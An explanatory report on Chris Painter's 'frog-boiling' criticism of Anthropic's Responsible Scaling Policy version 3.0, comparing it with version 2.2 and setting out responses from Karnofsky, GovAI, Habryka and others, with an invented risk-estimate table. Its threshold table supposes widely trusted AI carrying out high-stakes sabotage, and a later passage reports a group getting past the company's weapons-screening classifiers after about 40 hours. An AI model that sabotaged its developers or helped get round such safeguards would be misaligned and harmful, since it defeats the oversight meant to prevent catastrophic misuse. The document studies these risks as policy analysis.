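# Chris Painter's "frog-boiling" criticism of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3

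## What did Chris Painter say, and what policy change was he talking about?

In February 2026, Chris Painter, then director of policy at the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, made the "frog-boiling" criticism to TIME magazine about Anthropic's rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). The RSP is a voluntary document in which Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, sets out how it will manage catastrophic risks from its AI, on the scale of existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. Its best-known promise, dating from September 2023, was that Anthropic would not train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had adequate safeguards. Anthropic dropped that promise in version 3.0, introduced on 24 February 2026.

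TIME reported the change the same day. Issuepedia's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026), a wiki entry on the TIME article, reproduces its opening, which reports that Anthropic is "dropping the central pledge of its flagship safety policy". Painter, who had read an early draft of the new policy with Anthropic's permission, told TIME he was "concerned" that moving away from binary thresholds might allow a "frog-boiling" effect. TIME quotes only the words "concerned" and "frog-boiling" from him on this point. The term "binary thresholds" and the explanation of the metaphor, that danger could rise gradually with no single moment of alarm, are the magazine's paraphrase.

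In the fable, a frog dropped into hot water jumps out, but a frog in slowly heated water stays until it cooks. In AI policy, a binary threshold is a specified level of dangerous ability that a model either has or hasn't crossed in the company's judgment, and crossing it triggers a required response. Without that required response, each new model may look only a little more dangerous than the last, so there is never an obvious point to stop. Painter raised this as a possibility rather than a prediction.

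The rest of what he told TIME was milder. He found the change understandable and took it as a sign that Anthropic was moving into "triage mode" with its safety plans. Although he worried about what Anthropic was removing from the policy, he liked the new emphasis on risk reporting and published roadmaps, two of the main additions.

### METR and the if-then commitment

Painter was commenting on an idea that his own organisation, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), had helped to launch. METR tests AI models for dangerous capabilities and reviews companies' risk assessments. It started as ARC Evals, a team within the Alignment Research Center, and became a separate nonprofit in December 2023, according to METR's *Updates*. *Updates* also shows that Painter was METR's president by 30 September 2026, when METR published his written testimony to the US Senate. When Anthropic (2023) announced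 its first RSP on 19 September 2023, no other major AI company had one. In a text on that year's UK AI safety summit, Anthropic credited the Alignment Research Center with originally suggesting the idea.

A week after the announcement, ARC Evals (now METR) published its own account of the idea, *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). It defines an RSP as a policy that specifies what level of AI capability a developer can handle safely with its current protections, and under what conditions it would be too dangerous to keep deploying or scaling up until those protections improve. METR thanks Painter and Holden Karnofsky there for help with framing and language. Karnofsky later led the development of version 3.0 for Anthropic, according to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the research organisation GovAI's comparison of the old and new policies.

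Such a policy is built from if-then commitments, in which a developer promises to have certain safeguards in place, or stop, if a model reaches a certain capability. METR gave the example of biological weapons, where a language model might be able to walk a would-be terrorist through laboratory protocols. The developer would need to keep every user from getting that help and have security good enough to keep anyone from stealing the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. If it could not prevent the misuse, it would have to refrain from deploying the model, even internally. A developer that could not secure the weights would have to protect them as far as possible and build no more models with such capabilities until its security was good enough. In *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, a talk he gave as METR's policy director, Painter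 (2025) described policies of this kind as a way for companies to set conditional red lines.

METR wanted a good RSP to name the dangerous capabilities that would make further scaling unsafe, the protections needed to contain them, and the tests that would give early warning. It also wanted the developer to say whether it was prepared to pause if protections lagged, and to let outsiders check and criticise its actions, including any changes to the policy. METR expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and did not offer them as a substitute for regulation. It also said nobody could be sure of building tests that would reliably catch early warning signs without constant false alarms.

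METR also allowed for an exception, because an RSP could make matters worse if cautious developers slowed down while incautious ones rushed ahead. In some scenarios, a developer might keep scaling if it judged the risk from others unacceptably high and had exhausted other ways of preventing it, including intensive advocacy for regulation. But it would have to tell its employees, its board and state authorities that it was invoking the exception and that its own scaling was no longer safe.

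### How version 2.2 worked

Version 3 replaced version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which had been in force since 14 May 2025. Version 2.2 centred on pairing capability thresholds with required safeguards. A capability threshold was a level of ability, described in advance, at which existing protections would no longer be enough, and the required safeguards were the protections Anthropic had to have in place at that level. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 was the baseline, and ASL-3 added stronger defences against misuse and against theft of model weights by criminals, terrorists and other non-state attackers.

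Version 2.2 had four thresholds. Two concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons:

- CBRN-3 meant that a model could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use such weapons. Anthropic then owed ASL-3 protections for both deployment and security.
- CBRN-4 meant that a model could substantially improve the weapons development of a moderately resourced state programme. Anthropic expected this to call for ASL-4, whose contents it planned to specify later.

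The other two concerned AI that does AI research:

- AI R&D-4 meant that a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. It called for ASL-3 security and a written case that Anthropic had reduced the risks from models pursuing misaligned goals to acceptable levels.
- AI R&D-5 meant a dramatic acceleration of AI progress itself, and called for ASL-4 security at the least.

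Anthropic quantified the AI R&D-5 threshold using "effective compute", which counts both raw computing power and gains from better methods. It estimated that between 2018 and 2024 the computing power behind leading models grew about 4.2-fold a year, that better algorithms multiplied this by 2.8, and that improvements made after the main training run multiplied it by a further 3. Together, these made effective compute grow about 35-fold a year. A model would reach the threshold if it compressed two years of such growth into one, which is an increase of 35 squared, or roughly a thousandfold, in twelve months.

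Deciding whether a model had crossed a line took several steps. A full assessment fell due when a model showed a fourfold gain in effective compute on relevant tests, or when six months of improvements in fine-tuning and prompting had piled up. Anthropic's staff then had to map the ways in which the model could do harm, test it with its safety training out of the way, try as hard as a realistic attacker would to draw out its abilities, and forecast how much further those might go. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision. The burden of proof lay on the side of caution: if Anthropic could not show that a model was safely below a threshold, it would act as though the model had passed it. (Tests often leave that question open, which matters a good deal to the argument about alarms.)

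If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that were not ready, Anthropic could first use interim measures that gave the same level of assurance, such as blocking certain responses or moving the weights to an isolated network. If that failed, it would replace the model with a less capable one or, if the gap was in security, delete the weights. It would also not train any model of equal or greater capability until ASL-3 security was in place, and would pause a training run that reached that level. Anthropic thought the harsher steps would rarely be necessary. It set out this sequence only for ASL-3. At the higher thresholds, the obligation to stop rested on the general promise at the start of the policy.

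Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the old arrangement as a "binary trigger" that would halt training unless the company could be certain the AI would be safe. The decision did have two outcomes, but the standard was acceptable risk, not certainty. Crossing a threshold did not trigger a halt if the required safeguards were ready.

A footnote also allowed an exception to the promise. Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world. The reasoning was that Anthropic's models would then add little to the danger. If it lowered them, Anthropic would acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI systems, including its own, and invest significantly in making the case to the US government for regulation. Williams and Freund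 trace how this clause broadened from the 2023 version, which allowed a loosening only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. Few readers probably saw the footnote as central to the policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement about the first version, presents the commitment to pause scaling or delay deployment as perhaps the policy's most notable aspect, and says Anthropic was adopting the policy unilaterally.

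### What version 3.0 put in its place

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, starts from the premise that catastrophic risk depends on what all leading developers do, so that one company's restraint may achieve little or even backfire. (Anthropic has amended the text since, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by July.) The heart of version 3.0 is a table with three columns. The first describes a capability threshold, the second summarises what Anthropic plans to do by itself, and the third sets out what Anthropic thinks every frontier developer ought to do. In condensed form:

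| Capability threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| Non-novel chemical or biological weapons: AI can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use weapons with potential for catastrophic damage | Maintain or improve on ASL-3 protections | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophe by using the model or stealing its weights |
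| Novel chemical or biological weapons: AI can significantly help, for example, expert-backed teams to cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19 | Apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider set of uses; advise policymakers on detection and response | The same kind of argument, holding even against well-resourced attackers; probably security near RAND SL4 |
| High-stakes sabotage: widely trusted AI with broad access could plausibly make a later global catastrophe much more likely | Describe the systems' abilities, tendencies, monitoring and risk in Risk Reports | A strong argument that the systems will not carry out such sabotage |
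| Automated research: AI could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one | Ambitious security research, logging of all critical development work, alignment assessments, better attack testing, Risk Reports | A strong argument covering state-backed users, malicious insiders and the AI itself; probably security near RAND SL4 |

RAND SL4 is the fourth security level on the research organisation RAND's scale. It would protect model weights against theft by state-level adversaries. Williams and Freund point out that the old policy called this ASL-4 security. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to meet this level at the top research threshold. Under version 3.0, it appears only in the industry column, which Anthropic says it "cannot unilaterally and unconditionally commit" to following.

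The gap between the two columns varies by row and is widest where the models would be most dangerous. For non-novel weapons and for sabotage, Anthropic expects to keep meeting the industry standard, though it gives no guarantee. It states no such expectation for novel weapons. For automated research, it expects to lead the industry in risk-reducing practices but says it cannot by itself guarantee the safety of AI that advanced.

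Version 3 changed some of the thresholds, removing radiological and nuclear weapons and adding sabotage. Williams and Freund also note that Anthropic dropped the lower of the two research thresholds, the one about an entry-level researcher, along with the requirement to write an affirmative case when a model reached it. The remaining research threshold is the old AI R&D-5. Existing protections did not change.

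Anthropic now relies on two kinds of document for much of what the required safeguards used to do. One is the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic grades its own progress on these goals and calls them "not hard commitments", but it commits to trying not to weaken a goal simply because it has failed to reach it. The pressure to meet the goals is reputational, since staff, the board and the public can all see when one is missed.

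Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months rather than with each model release. If it deploys a model significantly more capable than those in the latest report, it will also publish an interim discussion. The reports cover all publicly deployed models, and internal models that Anthropic determines could pose significant extra risk, including any it deploys for large-scale, fully autonomous research. In each report, Anthropic must describe the threats it has considered, the evidence about what its models can do, and the protections in place. It must also discuss whether it believes it has crossed the thresholds in the table and, where relevant, whether it meets the matching standard, and explain whether the benefits justify the remaining risk.

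The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the reports. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals' systems pose the risk anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that oversees parts of Anthropic's governance, must also approve. Anthropic promises to acknowledge when it considers its models significantly risky in absolute terms, even if they contribute little to the total risk, which is the closest the new policy comes to the candour that the old footnote required.

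Anthropic says it will work toward regular external review, which it treats as an experiment. It commits to a full review only when a report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one at the automated research threshold, and is also so heavily redacted that a reader of the public version could not meaningfully judge its conclusions. Anthropic's own officers or governing bodies decide whether the redactions go that far. Reviewers must have no financial interest in the company. They receive a version with only legally necessary redactions and are free to publish their disagreements.

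### Where a duty to delay survives

An appendix to version 3.0 sets out what Anthropic will do in three competitive situations. If Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay development and deployment as needed for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match or exceed their overall protection, and delay until it can. If a single competitor has adopted a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to catch up, but will not necessarily delay.

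That leaves out a close race in which at least one serious rival is careless, the situation Anthropic gives as its reason for the rewrite. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. Both promises of delay also apply only to highly capable models, so a model that crossed the novel weapons threshold without reaching the automated research threshold would trigger neither. Both also depend on knowledge of other companies' work that Anthropic admits it will often lack.

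Version 3.0 still lists four thresholds, although TIME wrote of a move away from binary thresholds. The one for automated research still has consequences for review and, in some circumstances, for delay. Anthropic removed the standing duty to have adequate safeguards in place or stop, whatever other companies were doing. The old footnote meant that this duty was never absolute, but Williams and Freund describe the change of starting point well: Anthropic used to begin with strong requirements that it could lower if rivals fell short, and now begins with weaker ones that it will raise if rivals do the same or if it is clearly ahead.

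Version 3.0 also made a less visible change to how the policy handles doubt about a model's capabilities. Under version 2.2, a model counted as above the capability threshold unless Anthropic could show otherwise, whereas under version 3.0 it counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it is.

Suppose Anthropic has a model that it cannot show to be below the automated research threshold. Its security would not stop a state-backed thief, and a competitor with weaker safeguards is a few months behind. Under version 2.2, Anthropic would have had to treat the model as over the threshold and stop until its security improved, or invoke the footnote and publicly acknowledge how dangerous AI systems, including its own, had become. Under version 3.0, it would first have to decide whether the model counts as highly capable. Even if it does, neither promise to delay would apply, because of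 the competitor's position. Anthropic could still choose to pause, as Anthropic (2026) later stated explicitly. To continue, it would have to explain its reasoning in a Risk Report and, if that reasoning relied heavily on the competitor, get approval from its board and the Trust.

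## Why did Anthropic give up its commitment to stop, and how did other outsiders judge the change?

Anthropic's main reason was that stopping alone could make the world less safe. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) calls this a "collective action problem". If one developer paused to put safeguards in place while the others continued without strong ones, the company argues, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

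Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for Anthropic to stop training models, and that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

### What the argument assumes about rivals

This argument holds only if several things are true. Rivals must be close enough behind Anthropic to take the lead if it paused, and unwilling to pause themselves. Their safeguards must be worse than Anthropic's. And Anthropic must do more good by staying at the frontier than harm by adding another strong competitor to the race. Kaplan told TIME he had in mind a case where Anthropic added no risk beyond what others were already creating, which is easier to believe of a company in the middle of the pack than of one near the front.

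Anthropic doesn't argue for these assumptions in the policy. It gave up a standing promise because of a forecast about its competitors. In July 2026, in version 3.4, it still described the situation it feared as one that had not yet arisen.

Holden Karnofsky (2026) gives the fullest defence in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post he published on the day of the change, speaking for himself. He thinks the prisoner's dilemma is the wrong model for the current race. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by pressing on whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if both held back, so they could strike a bargain if they trusted each other. Karnofsky believes some companies not far behind the frontier would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. He chose not to name them, which makes the claim hard to check.

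Karnofsky's view is also in tension with the policy. Anthropic calls the race a collective action problem, while he writes that he doesn't think of it as a coordination problem at all. If every company would hold back given enough assurance that the others would too, promises to match each other's restraint could help, and version 3.0 has a few weak ones. But if some companies want to win regardless, only governments can hold them back.

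There is also some evidence that Anthropic can influence its rivals. In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic counts it as a success that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first RSP. A company that moved its competitors in 2023 can't treat their behaviour as simply given. (Publishing a framework costs far less than stopping, though, so the precedent only goes so far.)

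### Safeguards that one company may be unable to build

Anthropic's second reason was that it doubted it could put higher-level safeguards in place by itself at a reasonable cost, as it had with ASL-3. As an example, it cites RAND's fifth security level, SL5, which aims to stop top-priority operations by the world's most capable cyber powers. RAND describes SL5 as "currently not possible" and expects that reaching it would take help from the national security community.

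The immediate problem was smaller than reaching SL5, because version 2.2 called for something closer to SL4 at its top research threshold, and Karnofsky's argument is about that nearer target. He writes that Anthropic's leaders see a reasonable probability that models would cross the old policy's highest thresholds within two years. He sees no plausible way to protect the weights from state-backed attackers in that time except to pause, perhaps for years, or to restrict the models so heavily that the effect would be much the same.

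That is an insider's judgement without a published cost estimate, but one of Anthropic's harshest critics shares it. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, where Karnofsky posted, wrote in the comments that he had repeatedly told Anthropic employees they couldn't secure their systems against state-backed hackers and would change the standard before they had to meet it. He said almost all of them dismissed this. The premise therefore looks fairly solid, but it is harder to explain why Anthropic made the promise.

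Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea of RSPs in 2023, explains his own role. He assumed that companies knew what they could achieve and would push back on the rest. He also thought that some goals that seemed impossible might turn out to be possible. He already doubted that anyone could achieve security against states if powerful AI came soon, but he thought it was worth agreeing that it was desirable and working something out later. He didn't expect people to see the policy as hard promises that would be very difficult to revise.

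Anthropic says it recognised from the start that some of the later safeguards would probably be difficult or impossible for one company, but expected the dangers to be obvious enough by that stage for governments to help. Instead, policymakers turned towards competitiveness and economic growth, and safety gained little support at the US federal level. Anthropic had left ASL-4 and ASL-5 largely undefined, so it could have defined them to make compliance easy, but it said this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

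Karnofsky gives the politics less weight than the announcement does. He regards the lack of regulation as nothing new and says the rewrite was mainly about fixing design flaws. He also says it wasn't a response to high risk from current models, because he doesn't think their risk is high.

### Karnofsky's case for goals within reach

Karnofsky thinks the design flaws concern how a policy changes behaviour inside a company. In his view, a good target works as a "forcing function", making people do difficult work they would otherwise put off. His best example is resistance to jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions. To meet the ASL-3 standard for dangerous weapons, Anthropic had to build classifiers that screen its models' inputs and outputs, and run them cheaply enough in its live products. It also had to handle complaints from customers whose harmless requests the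 classifiers blocked, and get partner companies to run the same checks. Karnofsky believes none of this would have happened without something very like the RSP, although he isn't sure it deserved so much effort.

Habryka doubted there was much success to explain. He guessed that anyone could break through the safeguards in about ten hours, a trivial delay for someone serious about building a biological weapon. Other commenters pointed out that the jailbreak he cited involved a chemical weapon, which the safeguards weren't meant to cover. A member of the group behind that jailbreak said the group later got past the biological filters too, after roughly 40 hours of work, and that the hole had since been patched. This suggests that the safeguards provided real but limited protection.

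Security went less well. Employees disagreed about whether ASL-3 required protecting the weights even from skilled colleagues with authorised access, a goal Karnofsky thinks was unrealistic in the time available. The company put a lot of work into limiting how fast data could leave its systems, and he worries that it neglected duller improvements that would have made it safer overall. When Anthropic turned to ASL-4, the goals were so remote that it seemed to have to choose between attempting projects that were unlikely to succeed and making small improvements in the hope that the requirements wouldn't apply soon.

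He concludes that targets should be ambitious but achievable, and compares the old policy to trying to break the world record in a 5K, when aiming for a personal best would produce a faster time. He also thinks that strict rules that are very burdensome and bring little benefit pull safety staff away from more important work, tempt people to satisfy the wording and forget the purpose, and turn others against safety measures in general.

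In Karnofsky's best example, Anthropic improved its jailbreak resistance under the old policy, when it still faced the threat of having to stop, so the example can't show whether an achievable goal works as well without that threat. Karnofsky argues that most of the pressure came from everyone knowing that the company's leaders had publicly backed the goal, and that embarrassment and bad performance reviews remain a strong incentive. He accepts that this is an open question.

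Karnofsky still thinks a unilateral pause could be the right choice in some circumstances, and says he keeps a private document about what they might be. But he opposes promising one in advance, and doesn't think unilateral commitments of that kind "were ever a good idea". He thinks the right moment would depend on the politics at the time and on who would find the evidence convincing, and he has very little confidence that anyone could write those conditions down beforehand.

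### Was it commercial pressure?

Kaplan denied that Anthropic was giving in to the market, and told TIME that he didn't think the company was making "any kind of U-turn". Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge in the wake of the Pentagon's pressure* discussed the change alongside the US Defense Department's dispute with the company over military use of Claude. The timing suggests that the dispute didn't prompt the rewrite, since Karnofsky says he began pushing for it in February 2025, a year before its release.

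Commercial motives are harder to separate from the stated reasons, because competition is part of the argument. Karnofsky writes that Anthropic should balance risk reduction against business needs, and that it wouldn't stay competitive if it gave those needs almost no weight. Someone can hold that view sincerely and still profit from it. One commenter complained that hardly anybody had mentioned the money at stake for Karnofsky, through his wife, and for Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, if the company went public.

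### GovAI's judgement

Williams and Freund were "rather negative" at first, mainly because they thought that dropping the commitment made it more likely that Anthropic would deploy models with unacceptable risks. They became more positive as they studied the details. As they see it, Anthropic had three options:

- It could keep the promise and actually pause when its safeguards fell short, and so fall behind.
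- It could keep the promise and use the old exception for careless rivals when the time came. That would give it a reason to argue that its own models added little risk, even when they added a lot.
- It could drop the promise, explain why, and add other measures.

They prefer the last because they think being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments that the company won't follow. But they also say they had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. Anyone who had taken the promise at face value would see a much larger loss.

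Williams and Freund worry more about other companies. Eleven had adopted similar frameworks since 2023, many of them modelled on Anthropic's, and they fear that some will copy the weaker commitments without the Roadmap and Risk Reports. Karnofsky replies that he doesn't expect any leading company to slow down significantly because of such a policy anyway, so there is little harm in admitting it. He hopes that rivals will also publish reports and roadmaps, and that outsiders will compare them and shame the poor ones. That could work among companies that publish, but it doesn't address GovAI's concern about a company that drops its promise to pause and publishes nothing in return.

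Williams and Freund also object that Anthropic will be "grading its own homework". Karnofsky defends the narrow requirement for outside review, saying that caution is warranted because the practice is new. He argues that a reviewer would see highly sensitive material and then speak with great authority in public, and Anthropic would have little recourse if the reviewer were unreasonable. He adds that suitable reviewers are scarce, partly because many Anthropic employees have social ties to the AI safety community and could become major donors to the nonprofits that might review it. Even so, he thinks the requirement should ideally apply at a somewhat lower level of capability. Williams and Freund suggest other promises that would place little burden on Anthropic, such as minimum staffing for the Roadmap's goals.

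### Did Anthropic break a promise?

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) argues that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions, though he still expects the new policy to have some influence on Anthropic. Habryka, who gives the most detailed account of these assurances, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound the company and that he should hold it to the thresholds.

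Habryka also pointed to a public exchange with Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher. Someone complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would actually pause, and Hubinger answered that it was very clear. Hubinger now says he was describing the policy as it stood at the time and didn't claim it would never change. Habryka compared this to a website that assures a worried user it will never share private messages, then changes its privacy policy and shares them.

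Karnofsky answers that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that he expected a completely new kind of risk framework to change dramatically and would never have agreed that only the details would change. Another commenter replies that people had expected Anthropic to adjust the safeguards, not to remove the obligation to pause, which many saw as the whole point. Karnofsky grants that the complaints probably have some truth, but says he has seen few specifics about who promised what, or who made plans because of it. He accepts that the policy easily gave the impression of a commitment to pause unilaterally, and that "Anthropic is responsible for that".

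Anthropic had the right to amend its policy, but that doesn't settle whether people were wrong to rely on it. The dates support the critics on this point. Karnofsky was already arguing for the change in February 2025. That May, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still opened by describing the RSP as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Readers had no way of knowing that Karnofsky, who was advising on the policy, wanted to drop that commitment. However, the critics haven't, at least in this exchange, named anyone who took a job or made an investment because of the promise.

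### The case for pressing harder for regulation

If Anthropic is right that no company can safely stop alone, rules that bind every company become much more important. Williams and Freund argue that Anthropic's logic therefore requires it to push harder for regulation, and that its efforts so far seem to fall short, even allowing for the political climate. In version 3.0, Anthropic says its industry-wide recommendations would probably work best if third parties governed all the relevant developers. If it goes ahead despite high industry-wide risk, partly because rivals pose that risk anyway, it must also report what it did to raise public awareness and encourage regulation. It could do very little lobbying and still meet that requirement by describing what it did.

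Commenters argued over how much Anthropic was already doing. A defender listed its support for regulation, its funding of political committees that favour it, its trials of outside audits and its opposition to a ban on state AI laws. A critic answered that these measures wouldn't force Anthropic to make real sacrifices, such as delaying a model. Another said that Amodei could help create the missing political will by telling the public that a pause was possible and desirable. Karnofsky agrees that society "can't leave this up to the companies", but thinks the leader in a race is the most credible party to propose ending it. On that view, staying ahead helps bring about regulation only if Anthropic uses its position to argue for it.

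Habryka thinks that the plan of building tests for dangerous capabilities and tying promises to the results has failed, a criticism that also applies to METR. He thinks people who worry about AI should instead campaign for measures that slow it down directly, such as legal liability for harm or a halt to new data centres. Karnofsky replies that he has seen even less political support for slowing AI outright. In his view, testing for dangerous capabilities and adding matching protections has changed how companies behave and has already been incorporated into law.

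## Would fixed thresholds have sounded an alarm that regular risk reports would miss?

TIME printed Painter's metaphor without a full argument, so what follows is a reconstruction, and he might put it differently. A company's models become more dangerous gradually. Every few months the company publishes a risk report, and readers judge it mainly against the previous one. The difference is always small, so no single report makes staff, directors or governments feel they have to act. After a few years the company is running a risk it would have refused at the start, though nobody decided to accept it.

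A fixed threshold is meant to prevent this, because the company sets it in advance and compares every model with it. Painter also argued for fixed thresholds in his 2025 talk on the grounds that people who think dangerous AI is far off, or a fantasy, have no reason to object to them, since if they are right the thresholds will never require anything. Such agreement is probably harder to get once a model is near a threshold and stopping would cost a lot of money.

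The argument holds only if the steps are small and tests can show which side of a threshold a model is on. It also matters who the frog is, because a threshold might alert the company but not the public and governments, or the reverse. Engadget took Painter to mean the company, which might rationalise its way into conduct it once condemned. TIME's explanation, that there might be no single moment of alarm, could equally apply to the public and its governments.

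### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a company estimates the chance that its models will cause a catastrophe in the coming year, and has set a threshold of 0.5%. The estimate is 0.1% in the first report and 1.5 times the previous estimate in each later one. Any estimate could be three times too high or too low. These numbers are invented.

| Report | Best estimate | Plausible range | Position against the 0.5% line |
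|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10% | 0.03% to 0.30% | Below |
| 2 | 0.15% | 0.05% to 0.45% | Below |
| 3 | 0.23% | 0.08% to 0.68% | Crossing can't be ruled out |
| 4 | 0.34% | 0.11% to 1.01% | Unclear |
| 5 | 0.51% | 0.17% to 1.52% | Unclear, but best estimate is over |
| 6 | 0.76% | 0.25% to 2.28% | Unclear |
| 7 | 1.14% | 0.38% to 3.42% | Unclear |
| 8 | 1.71% | 0.57% to 5.13% | Above |

These numbers fit Painter's worry. Each rise is much smaller than the possible error, so the company could truthfully write in every report that it had found no clear change since the last one. Yet by the eighth report, the estimated risk is 17 times what it was in the first. With a fixed threshold and the burden of proof in version 2.2, the company would have had to act at the third report, when it could no longer show that the risk was below the threshold, even though its best estimate was still less than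 half the threshold.

But the same table also supports Anthropic's case. At the third report, the company can tell others only that it can't rule out having crossed the line. It can't prove the crossing to a sceptic until the eighth report. Version 3.0 sets a pace of one report every three to six months, so the wait would be 15 to 30 months. If Anthropic stopped at the third report, it couldn't prove during that time that it had needed to stop.

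The length of the unclear period depends on how accurate the tests are and how fast risk grows. If estimates could be wrong only twofold, the period would last 9 to 18 months, from the fourth report to the seventh. If they could still be wrong threefold but risk tripled with each report, it would last 6 to 12 months, from the second report to the fourth. Risk that triples between reports isn't rising gradually, though, so very fast progress weakens Painter's argument as well as Anthropic's.

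### What happened at the old thresholds

Anthropic entered this unclear stretch, which it calls the "zone of ambiguity", in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the model did clearly better than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on some proxy tests for weapons work. Some outside experts who probed the model for weaknesses also reported that it behaved qualitatively differently from anything they had tested before. Anthropic had not determined that the model needed ASL-3 safeguards, but it could no longer rule that out, so it switched them on as a precaution. It said it might return to the ASL-2 baseline if the model turned out to be below the threshold.

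The threshold worked inside Anthropic, which acted on doubt without waiting for proof. The company was already building the safeguards in October 2024, and after releasing Sonnet 3.7 it decided to apply them to its next most advanced model even if it had not yet determined that they were necessary. The difference between models was also not small if experienced testers could see it, so this case is a poor example of frog-boiling.

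The threshold did much less to alarm people outside Anthropic. The company had hoped that reaching a threshold would produce evidence it could take to other companies and governments. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported an extensive wet-lab trial, a study of practical laboratory work, but the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are released before the studies finish. More than nine months after Anthropic activated the safeguards, Karnofsky wrote that the company still lacked compelling evidence of high risk.

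The threshold for an entry-level AI researcher, AI R&D-4, is closer to what Painter described, because models were approaching a fixed threshold and Anthropic was finding it increasingly hard to tell whether they had crossed it. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic announced that it had determined Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold. It added that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on more subjective judgement than it would like. It had reported the same difficulty with the previous model, Opus 4.5.

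Anthropic didn't rely on that judgement alone. When it launched Opus 4.5, it had promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable, and it published the Opus 4.6 report when it announced that model. The approaching threshold therefore led Anthropic to do work similar to the written case it would have had to make if it had declared the threshold crossed. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz agreed that releasing the model under ASL-3 was right, but thought the process behind the decision was breaking down and wasn't on track to give reliable answers for Opus 5.

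When version 3.0 dropped this threshold, it also dropped a question that had at least made Anthropic admit in public how unsure it was.

Neither episode tested the promise to stop, whose loss worried Painter and others. The ASL-3 safeguards were ready when Opus 4 came out, and AI R&D-4 called for the written case plus security that Anthropic already had. Version 2.2 never required Anthropic to stop because of a model it released, so there is no record of whether it would have stopped, or of how governments would have reacted if it had.

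### Whether a pause would convince anyone

Karnofsky thinks that if a company pauses when it can't show that risk is low, but can't make a broadly compelling case that it is high, most people will see it as "crying wolf". In the current political climate, he writes, Anthropic would look deluded and over-alarmist, while its rivals would be spurred on and would probably find it easier to raise money and recruit. He also doubts that using the old policy's exception for cases where rivals were careless would have caused productive alarm. He expects other developers would have learned that a company can scrap its commitments once they become inconvenient and nobody will do anything about it.

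Williams and Freund disagree about the signal. They argue that a pause would have been credible evidence that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and that it could have spurred action on the collective problem. They don't expect the same reaction to a Risk Report that finds the risk unacceptably high and still defends deployment. This is plausible, because a pause is a much bigger sacrifice for the company than publishing a worrying paragraph, and readers have reason to discount a warning from a company that carries on as before.

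The disagreement is partly about timing. Karnofsky doesn't rule out a pause, but he objects to promising one as soon as the company believes its systems are dangerous, because he now thinks it will probably believe this well before it can convince others. In the invented example, the company believes it by the third report but can't convince others until the eighth. A promise to stop at the eighth would avoid the charge of crying wolf, but by then the company would be running more than three times the risk it had set as its limit. Such a promise also wouldn't address the problem of careless rivals. Version 3.0 contains no such promise for a close race, even when the evidence is clear.

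Painter had anticipated much of this in his 2025 talk, where he warned that it was getting harder for companies to argue that their models couldn't do harm. METR had spent months designing AI research tasks that took skilled people eight hours, and models already did about as well on them as those people did in their first two hours. He suggested that companies might have to tie their thresholds to other evidence, such as how much they used AI in their own research, or reports of incidents. They might also have to accept that a model was capable of harm and show that they could control it. He feared that this would happen too slowly and that companies would make "half-spirited efforts" to show that their models lacked abilities they actually had.

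He also thought developers were quite likely to face pressure to cross their own red lines because a rival had. Above all, he wanted to avoid companies pretending to manage a risk that they no longer managed. He thought the public and governments might know how to solve the problem if several companies said openly that they were crossing lines they wished everyone had to respect. He even approved of language in a new Google framework that, as he recalled it, made its commitments depend on what others did, because governments could see from it where the problem lay.

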